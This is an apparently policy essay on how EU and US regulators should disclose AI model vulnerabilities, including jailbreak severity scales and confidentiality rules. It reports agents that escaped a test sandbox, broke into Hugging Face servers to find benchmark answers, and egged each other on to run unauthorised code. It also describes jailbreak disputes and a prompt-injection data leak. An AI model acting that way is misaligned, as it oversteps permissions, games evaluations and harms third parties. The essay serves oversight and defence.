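# What regulators should publish about AI model vulnerabilities found during enforcement

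## What investigators find in AI models and where it gets published

A large language model is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that answers requests in ordinary language. It can also carry out tasks by itself if it is given tools such as a browser or an email account, and developers then call it an agent. The companies that build these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, and run separate filters on the models' inputs and outputs. These safeguards sometimes fail, and so does the ordinary software around the model.

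Regulators in the European Union and the United States now investigate such failures. They collect internal test results, incident reports and logs of what a model did, which can include the exact text that triggered the failure. When regulators announce cases, file complaints and explain decisions, they have to decide how much of the failure to describe in public.

### Three kinds of finding

The decision depends first on what the investigators have found. Three kinds of weakness matter here, and each calls for a different repair.

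A **jailbreak** is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a user might word a request so that a chatbot helps them break into a company's network instead of refusing. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of forbidden request. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards for every user at once, although a reworded version of the jailbreak may get through later.

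**Exploitable misalignment** is a model's tendency to act against its developer's or user's intentions in a way that an outsider can deliberately trigger. For example, a shopping assistant might start misleading its customer whenever a seller's page contains a certain cue. The user has done nothing wrong and is the likely victim. Because the tendency is part of what the model has learned, a filter may hide it without removing it, and fixing it may require more training.

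A **security flaw** is a weakness in the software, permissions or data handling around a model that lets someone cross a security boundary. For example, a bug in a chatbot service could let one customer read another's stored conversations. Software companies have developed standard practices for reporting and patching such flaws over decades.

A finding can fall into more than one of these categories. Suppose an assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a document and deletes a file. The model followed text it should have ignored, but someone also gave the assistant permission to delete files. An official can still ask which change would prevent the harm and who can make it.

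### Harm that no outsider triggered: the Hugging Face incident

The word "exploitable" in the second definition excludes much bad behaviour, including the episode that prompted most of the current investigations. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into programs to retrieve hidden answers. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, and ran them in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet.

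OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how AI agents got out of a test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data, but did not improve their scores. OpenAI called the episode a warning of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

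That phrase puts the central behaviour outside all three kinds of finding. Nobody jailbroke the models, because OpenAI had already lowered their refusals for the test. No outsider triggered the behaviour, and the model that drove most of the activity was an internal research prototype that the public could not use. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's flagship models, played a smaller part. Someone who reads that a model broke out of a test to cheat does not learn how to cause it, so a regulator could describe this conduct quite fully at little risk.

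The same file also contains more sensitive material. The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown security flaw in Artifactory, a program that many companies could be running. OpenAI (2026) reported that flaw and others to the vendor. Until the vendor releases a fix and its customers install it, a precise description would help attackers.

OpenAI also found that its agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents", which left them open to manipulation. In one exchange, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. No outsider was involved in the exchange OpenAI describes. But if a product on sale had the same weakness, a stranger might be able to steer the agent by leaving a message where it would read it, which would make the weakness exploitable misalignment.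 An official therefore has to sort a case file item by item, because a single label for the whole incident would either suppress harmless facts or release dangerous ones.

### Where a finding becomes public

An enforcement record is any document that a regulator makes or releases in a case. Some of these records stay with the regulator until it chooses to publish them, but it has only partial control over others.

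| Record | What it may contain about a weakness | Who decides what the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, speech or notice of a case | The subject of the inquiry, perhaps the incident | The regulator |
| Demand for documents or testimony | Questions that hint at what investigators suspect | The regulator, unless someone passes the demand on |
| Evaluation or inspection report | Test methods, model outputs, results | The regulator, within confidentiality rules |
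| Complaint, order or decision | The facts behind the charge and the required repair | The regulator, and a judge once the case is in court |
| Settlement or binding commitments | Promised repairs, from which a reader may infer the weakness | The regulator, after negotiating with the company |
| Court exhibit or transcript | Logs, emails, expert reports | The party that files it, and the judge |
| Reply to a freedom-of-information request | Potentially any document in the file | The agency under disclosure law, and a court on appeal |

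The European version of this list follows from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the European Commission's AI Office can demand documentation and, if that proves insufficient, evaluate a model directly, with access that may extend to source code. The Office can then require a company to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make a company's promises binding or impose a fine. Each step produces documents, and an evaluation report is the most likely of these to contain a working jailbreak.

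The AI Office also learns of weaknesses from outsiders. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. An official there may know of an attack method that the model's developer has never seen.

Events in the autumn of 2026 already showed the limits of a regulator's control over what gets published. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent demands to two AI companies on 14 October. The next morning, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) described the demands' length and contents, citing a source familiar with them. Also on 14 October, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI in a separate case about the safety of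 its chatbot. Two weeks earlier, Florida's attorney general had asked a court for a temporary injunction against the company, and a public interest law group had sued it over the Hugging Face breach, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). Plaintiffs in such suits can seek internal documents and file them as exhibits, including pages the FTC may have withheld.

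Companies publish too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, five days before OpenAI acknowledged its part in the incident. By the end of August, OpenAI had published a full technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own. A reader who compares a redacted decision with these documents may be able to work out what was removed, even if the redaction seems adequate when the decision is read alone.

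### Who is investigating now

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, among other powers, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. But in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes talks with companies about technical compliance as "a first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where talks are not sufficient. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who likewise promised "constructive dialogue".

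This preference affects what gets published, because a dialogue that ends in agreement may produce no decision, and what the Commission learned about a model's weaknesses can then stay in correspondence and meeting notes. Expert advice can also stay unpublished. The Commission convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, and it had each member sign a declaration of confidentiality before starting work. Staffing also limits publication. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 people, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance, and some of the same people would presumably have to judge what is safe to release.

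Formal steps still came quickly. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, and Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

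A month later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, made a small publication decision of her own when she spoke publicly about the requests without naming either company, though the press named both the same day.

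It is disputed whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Constantin reports that some lawyers interpret its research exemption as covering testing. If they are right, the Commission may never issue a decision on what happened in the test environments, and the companies' reports would remain the main public account.

In the United States, the FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, Curi reports, for documents on security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency planned to question executives and send further demands to third-party AI organisations. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In a statement quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *FTC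 subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

The FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive conduct towards consumers. The request for marketing materials suggests that a complaint could compare what a company told its customers about safety with what its safeguards did. Such a complaint has to describe the failure in some way to support the charge of deception.

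Neither investigation appears to have produced a public outcome by early December 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still questioning the two companies on 24 November. Both regulators therefore still have to decide what to publish.

### Who needs the page, and who else reads it

The case for publishing starts with how the public learned of the July incident. "We learned of it from a corporate blog," complained Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. A company at fault may describe an incident honestly, and OpenAI's account was detailed, but OpenAI chose what to include. Customers need information more urgently because they must decide whether to keep using a product, switch off a feature or check their own systems for damage.

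Other developers need the facts because they are likely to face the same problem. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing the company hard to share what it had learned. Without waiting for OpenAI, the Cloud Security Alliance published its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's first statement. Hundreds of corporate security chiefs had reviewed the post-mortem before it came out.

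Attackers can also read what is published about vulnerabilities. For security flaws, publishing in stages reduces this problem. On 21 July OpenAI said only that its models had used an unknown flaw in a piece of third-party software, which it had reported to the vendor. It named the product a week later and published its technical findings on 26 August. Staging works less well for jailbreaks, because the text of the prompt may be the whole attack and there may be no patch that fully fixes the problem. With exploitable misalignment, a description that helps customers watch for the behavior can also show attackers how to exploit it.

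### Three cases

Three invented cases will serve to test the rules and practices that an official can draw on.

**Case A** concerns a closed model, one that outsiders can use only through its developer's servers. The developer hands over documents that include an internal report on a universal jailbreak, which gets the model to help with many kinds of cyberattack. The report includes the working prompts. The developer had advertised the model as resistant to this sort of misuse, and the regulator wants to charge the developer with deception. The prompts are the best proof that the advertising was false, but they are also the most dangerous material in the file.

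In **Case B**, a software firm sells businesses an email assistant built on another company's model. When the assistant reads an email containing an attacker's instructions, it sends the attacker private data from the mailbox. A customer notices and complains to the regulator. This is a security flaw because the assistant has permission to send data where it should not, though the model's tendency to follow instructions in incoming emails contributes to it. The firm can narrow the permissions, and the model's developer can train the model to follow such instructions less often. Until one of them acts, customers could protect themselves by turning the assistant off, but they would need to be told about the flaw.

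**Case C** involves an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The regulator's own evaluators discover that the model deceives its users in a certain context and otherwise answers honestly. This is exploitable misalignment, because anyone who knows the context can trigger the deception. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot recall the copies that people already hold, and it does not know who most of those people are. If the regulator names the context, the businesses running those copies can test for it, but anyone who wants to deceive their users can also reproduce it.

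## Establishing what was found and how serious it is

Before officials can decide what to publish, they need to know what the investigators found and how much harm it could do. In June 2026 the US government acted on a reported jailbreak while both were still in dispute, and it does not appear to have published its own assessment since.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the White House that its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White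 House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's safeguards, WIRED reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

On Friday 12 June officials spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's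 Claude Fable 5* records that the whole order ended on 30 June.

The government published little in its own name. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) broke the news of the letter the same day, citing an unnamed official who attributed it to another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos. Reuters saw a copy on 15 June. Its report, carried by Dawn, said the letter expressed Lutnick's fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. By Anthropic's account, the letter contained no specifics about the weakness.

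Officials' other remarks were mostly about the company's conduct. Some told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity (*They screwed us*, 2026). Another blamed its "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*). None of these remarks describes what the jailbreak did.

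Anthropic published more. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It outlined the technique in a sentence and said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, already known software flaws. In a fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), the company said that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail missing from its first statement.

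Amazon published nothing about the finding. A spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that "we don't share the details of these discussions". Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion to the report. Her view was the closest thing to an outside opinion in those first days, but Anthropic had chosen her to read the report.

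The government gave no explanation even when the affair ended. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress" in addressing the models' risks, according to Fortune (2026). In September he said, "They've done what we asked", quoted in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

### What the two sides disagreed about

In its defence, Anthropic reports that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. Every model it tested, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could also reproduce the single piece of exploit code. The company concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which Fable 5's filters blocked as a precaution.

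Officials were not persuaded and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, Fortune (2026) reports. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. The two sides also disagreed about whether to call the bypass a jailbreak. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that it did not amount to a jailbreak that would let people use the model without its guardrails, according to the Washington Examiner.

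Some of this disagreement arose because the parties were assessing different things. Anthropic measured what Amazon's researchers had obtained, while the NSA's reported view concerned what someone might obtain by removing the guardrails from an unusually capable model. Both could be right, because a technique that yields only routine results on the targets its finders tried may still work on harder ones. Testers could find out by running the technique on tasks that weaker models fail. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it describes no such test.

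The company fixed the reported problem anyway by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also stops more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department that issued the order had testers who could have supplied a public assessment.

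The courts were unlikely to determine how serious the jailbreak was. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a suit to strike down the order, brought by Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada. The customer argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers. Mayer Brown points out that the department had told industry in three advisory opinions that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A judge could decide that question without ruling on the jailbreak's severity.

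A short public finding could have cleared up much of the confusion without publishing any prompts. It would have named the model, which published accounts did not do consistently. The official quoted on 12 June spoke of Mythos, while Anthropic was defending the safeguards on Fable 5. The finding would also have stated whether government testers had reproduced the result, what kind of output they got, whether other public models gave the same output, and what repair would end the order. Rival developers could then have judged whether their own models risked similar treatment. Investors had an interest too, because Anthropic's planned share listing faced the risk of another shutdown at the government's discretion (Bove, 2026).

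Such a finding would not have settled how much risk justifies withdrawing a product, or ended the officials' distrust of the company. No one could have written it carefully on 12 June, less than a day after Amazon's call, but the order lasted 18 days. Two weeks into it, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, still described the jailbreak's severity as contested.

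### How the CJS scale works

Anthropic concluded that developers and governments had no common way to express how serious a jailbreak is. In July it published an early draft of a common scale, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). The steps are roughly exponential, so each level is several times more serious than the one below. A grader determines the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

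Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as scanners, public exploit kits and weaker AI models. The top score of 4 goes to output that would have severe consequences if misused and that either matches a human expert's work or greatly speeds experts up. Unreliable output scores lower because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the parts that work. If the gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or widespread it is.

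Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero. The third axis, ease of weaponization, measures how little effort and skill at prompting language models someone who already has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. Hacking skill counts under capability gain. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

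The grader adds up the four scores and reads the level from a table. A sum can hide one very serious feature, so graders may raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. For example, a narrow and unreliable technique will score poorly on breadth and ease, yet it might still uncover a critical, unknown flaw in widely used software. Anthropic gives this as one ground for raising the level. Two others are that no fix is likely soon, and that the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other open findings. The rule stops a developer from arguing the level down at the end, but the developer can still give low scores at the start.

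Because capability gain depends on what else is available, the same output can get different grades at different times. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbroken model had found it that month and no other tool could. The gain to an attacker would have been large and the grade high. If a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today, both are zero because every scanner already detects it. As SecurityBrief New Zealand summarises the rule, a technique is severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or substantially cuts the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs.

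Regulators should therefore date each severity grade, because enforcement cases can run for years while public models improve within months. An official who graded a jailbreak when it entered the case file should grade it again shortly before publishing, since many models may by then produce output that only one could produce at the start.

Publishing a vulnerability changes its discoverability score. A confidential jailbreak scores zero, but gets the full score as soon as its text appears in a public decision. It makes sense to grade the finding twice, once as it stands and once as if the planned text were already public. The difference roughly measures the harm that publication would add. A jailbreak that already circulates widely may get a high grade both times, and describing it would give attackers little new information.

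In the June case, the scale would have narrowed the dispute to the capability gain, which outside testers could have checked in days. By Anthropic's account of its tests, the gain was zero or close to it, and a zero ends the grading. By the officials' account, the gain was large. Anthropic's own defence in June, though, was that other models could do the same, and in July that argument became the test that can stop the grading.

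### Other scales

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June for the government to use in assessing jailbreaks. Universality is whether a jailbreak works for a single prompt, for many within one domain or across several domains. Depth is whether it works only in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or while the model carries out a long task as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, allowing for what people could get elsewhere. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

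Much of this overlaps with CJS, but CJS has no direct counterpart to depth. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours but needed days to extend the method to longer tasks with an agent. Depth matters because a technique that works only for single answers might yield advice, while one that keeps working through a long task could get the model to carry out much of an attack. CNAS also covers more than CJS, since its axes apply to chemical or biological weapons as well as hacking, but it offers no formula for combining the axes.

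Both schemes draw partly on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which software companies have used for nearly two decades to rate the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, how hard the attack is, and how much it damages a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

| | CJS | CNAS's axes | CVSS base score |
|---|---|---|---|
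| Subject | Jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks | Jailbreaks in any dangerous domain | Flaws in software |
| What the attacker gains | Capability beyond existing tools | Danger of the unlocked content | Power to read, alter or disable a system |
| Reach | Number of distinct targets and tasks | Prompts and domains covered; length of task | Whether damage spreads beyond the flawed component |
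| Effort | Prompting skill and work needed | No separate axis | Complexity, access and privileges needed |
| Spread of the method | Discoverability | Diffusion | Left out |
| Result | A level from 0 to 4 that graders may only raise | Four judgements | A number from 0 to 10 |

Experience with CVSS suggests how people may misuse a jailbreak score. A high CVSS score does not mean that anyone is attacking the flaw or that the affected machine holds anything valuable. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research in which choosing what to repair by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random. It also reports that the US cybersecurity agency has stopped setting federal repair deadlines by CVSS score and now uses a decision tree that accounts for more of the circumstances. CJS has a similar gap. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is a much bigger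 problem in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot, and the four CJS axes do not capture this difference.

### Who does the grading

A more basic objection is that developers would be grading the severity of flaws in their own models. Rich Barton-Cooper, who tests models for jailbreaks, and Adam Gleave, who leads the testing organisation FAR.AI, support CJS and want other companies to join it. But in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), they complain that companies mostly grade reports against unpublished criteria, so a finding that one developer treats as top severity may hardly interest another. Developers also like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to grade low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an appeal to an independent expert. A company that overruled the expert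 would need its leadership's approval, and the override would appear in published statistics.

Gleave's organisation sells or supplies the kind of testing that such a system would require, so it also has an interest here. The complaint still fits what happened in June, when the main public tests of the jailbreak came from the company whose product was off the market. Resilient Cyber similarly argues that a scale maintained by the graded companies will lack credibility, and that an independent standards group would be a better owner. Its author helped to found one candidate, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System of the security foundation OWASP.

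On 10 November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, followed with its own proposal for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A common scale should make grades from different companies easier to compare. The objection about self-grading still applies as long as member companies assign the scores.

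Government grading solves the conflict of interest only if outsiders can see the criteria. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI capabilities but declined to release it. A regulator that publishes a grade should also publish the scale, the date and the name of whoever assigned the scores. If its figures differ from the developer's, it can give both and explain which axis they differ on. It can disclose all of this without revealing how to exploit the vulnerability.

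### What a grade leaves out

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process to take in reported jailbreaks, reproduce them and their variants, test them on models from across the industry, grade them and authorise disclosure. The June executive order established a vulnerability clearinghouse that could take on some of this work. Whoever does it, deciding what to publish requires several facts that a single grade doesn't provide.

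Investigators need to reproduce a vulnerability before they grade its severity. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may succeed once and then fail ten times. One success in a log proves that a jailbreak can work, but is weak evidence of how often it does. Investigators should record the model's exact version and settings, the number of attempts and the number of successes. The version matters because a developer can change a closed model overnight, after which outsiders can no longer check the original result.

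How serious a success rate is depends partly on how many attempts an attacker can make. If a prompt works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A technique that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. A 99% block rate may therefore protect well against an attacker whom the developer spots after five tries, but poorly against one who can try all day. The seriousness also depends on what gets through. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic says the answers that still get through lack the detail to help an attacker.

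Testers can use the same arithmetic to decide how many attempts to make before they call something fixed. If they try a technique 300 times and it never works, they can be about 95% confident that its true success rate is below 1%. Twenty straight failures would only show that the rate is probably below 14%. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that the prompt stays the same, but real attackers change their prompts.

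Next, the investigators need to test other companies' models. If a weaker public model produces the same output without any jailbreak, the finding is less serious, as Anthropic argued in June. But if the same technique works on other companies' models, the finding is more serious, because more products are exposed and more developers need time to respond. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores a technique partly by how many models and vendors it affects.

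One model's test results are a poor guide to another's. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four leading models under identical conditions in July. Testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each but did not break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that withstands one test can still be vulnerable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that a universal jailbreak had recently gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

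How serious a vulnerability is and whether it can be fixed are separate questions. Reworded versions of a jailbreak may still work after the developer fixes the original, and Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. An official should therefore ask exactly what the developer has blocked, and have testers try variants before treating a jailbreak as safe to describe.

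Finally, the official needs to know how much is already public. CNAS's diffusion axis separates a technique described openly from a prompt posted openly, and the prompt saves an attacker more work. Sometimes only a claim of success is public. For example, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have broken Fable 5, while Anthropic maintained on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for it. A regulator who confirms such a claim, or confirms which of several rumoured methods works, may be telling attackers something new even if the full method was already online.

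### Grading the three cases

Anthropic designed CJS for findings like Case A, the universal jailbreak in a closed model. Breadth is high because the jailbreak gets the model to help with many kinds of cyberattack. Ease of weaponization is probably also high because the report includes working prompts, though testers should check how many tries they take. Discoverability is zero for now if only the developer and the regulator have the report, but it would rise to the maximum if the complaint included the prompts.

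The regulator cannot establish the remaining factor, capability gain, from the file alone. Its testers should give the same tasks to weaker public models. If those models fail and the jailbroken one performs like an expert, the finding is likely to be rated high or critical. If the weaker models do just as well, the finding is CJS-0 under the draft, however alarming the prompts look. The developer's own grade may be in the report, but a company facing a deception charge has a strong incentive to understate the severity.

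The grade does not decide the legal case, because a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards is evidence against the developer's advertising even if the output is available elsewhere. A low grade would help the regulator by letting it describe its proof more openly.

CJS would badly understate the severity of Case B, the email assistant that leaks mailbox data. The attacker does not want the model's help with hacking, so the capability gain is zero and CJS would grade the flaw "informational", even though strangers can read customers' private email. CVSS fits much better. The CVSS 3.1 base score is 7.5, or high, if the attacker can send the email over the internet with no special difficulty and no account on the system, the assistant reads it without anyone clicking, the attack exposes the whole mailbox but changes and disables nothing, and the damage stays within the assistant's own system.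 If the user first has to ask the assistant to open the message, the score falls to 6.5, or medium.

Neither number reflects how many customers use the product or whose mail it handles. A law firm's mailbox and a shop's newsletter account would get the same score. CVSS also doesn't account for an assistant that obeys the hidden instruction only some of the time, so the success rate should appear beside the score. The investigators should also test other assistants built on the same model. If those leak too, the model's tendency to follow instructions in emails contributes more to the problem than the one firm's permissions, and the regulator has information about products outside its case.

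Neither scale fits Case C, the open-weight model that deceives its users in a certain context. CJS does not apply because the case does not involve bypassing a safeguard to get help with an attack, and a CVSS score would be artificial because nobody crosses a security boundary. Parts of the CNAS scheme still apply, such as how many people could reproduce the behaviour and whether it persists through long tasks. According to Resilient Cyber, OWASP's scoring system covers misaligned agents, but it had only reached version 0.8 and focused first on the risks of agents.

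For now, a written assessment of severity would mislead readers less than a single score. The evaluators should report how often the model deceives users in the triggering context and elsewhere, over enough runs to rule out chance. A model that misleads users 40% of the time in one context and 1% of the time elsewhere has a different problem from one that misleads them 6% of the time in that context and 4% elsewhere. The evaluators should also describe how the deception could harm a user, who can create the triggering context, and whether the behaviour persists in modified versions that other companies have built from the model. They should record that no fix can reach every existing copy, which would be a reason to raise the grade under CJS.

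## What the law requires and forbids regulators to publish

Once officials have graded a finding, they need to know how much of it they may publish or withhold. Some laws require a regulator to publish its decisions, while others forbid it to disclose what companies have told it. Freedom-of-information laws let anyone request a document and require the regulator to justify a refusal. Legislators wrote many of these rules with business secrets in mind, such as source code or sales figures. A working jailbreak is dangerous whether or not it is anyone's secret, so the rules give some jailbreaks strong protection from disclosure and others almost none.

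### The European Union: confidentiality under the AI Act

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* gives the text of the main European rule. The Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the AI Act must respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in doing so. The interests to be protected include trade secrets and other confidential business information, the effectiveness of investigations, and public and national security.

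The security ground is important because the business ground has gaps. Under the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets, information qualifies only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer's internal jailbreak report might meet that definition, but a jailbreak from a public forum does not. A jailbreak discovered by the European Commission's own evaluators is not the developer's secret either. The developer may not even know of it, because *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to make a developer switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests.

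To keep such findings confidential, an official would have to rely on public security grounds. Even those may not apply, because Article 78 covers information "obtained" by the authorities, a word that fits a company's documents better than the evaluators' own results. The EU's courts have not settled the point because the Commission's powers are too new.

Article 78 leaves the Commission free to issue warnings, so an official can tell customers to switch off a leaking email assistant. The article does not specify how much detail a warning may contain. Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for, so the AI Office should not keep a collection of working prompts after its cases end.

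### What an accused company may see

Regulation 2026/1755 took effect on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). It governs the Commission's evaluations of models and the proceedings that can end in a fine. Under Article 8, the company gets access to the case file once the Commission notifies it of preliminary findings. The company receives the documents mentioned in those findings, with confidential parts removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file, but they may not pass anything on to the company's staff.

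In exceptional circumstances the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers, but only if it first decides that the likely harm to whoever submitted the document outweighs the document's importance to the defence. Harm to anyone else does not count. For example, if a security researcher reports a jailbreak that also works on three other companies' models, showing the report to the advisers would not harm the researcher, so the Commission could not withhold it because of the risk to those companies. It could still reduce that risk by making the advisers read the report at its own premises.

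The right of access does not extend to confidential information or to the Commission's internal documents. Under Article 8, however, this limit does not stop the Commission "disclosing and using information necessary to prove an infringement". The clause allows the Commission to disclose evidence to prove a case, but does not oblige it to publish that evidence.

The word "necessary" also restricts it. In a European version of Case A, the universal jailbreak in a closed model, the Commission would have to prove that the safeguards failed. Its public decision could report the test conditions, the success rate and the kind of output, and the company's advisers could check the actual prompts in the file.

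### Marking the confidential parts

Under Article 9, the Commission may not disclose business secrets or other confidential information in documents it has obtained for formal proceedings. It can set companies a deadline for marking passages they consider confidential, including any in its own decision. It can also require them to justify each claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what each redaction removes. If a company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

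The Commission can reject a confidentiality claim or find an overriding interest in disclosure. In either case, it tells the company, which has one week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can adopt a reasoned decision setting a release date at least a week ahead.

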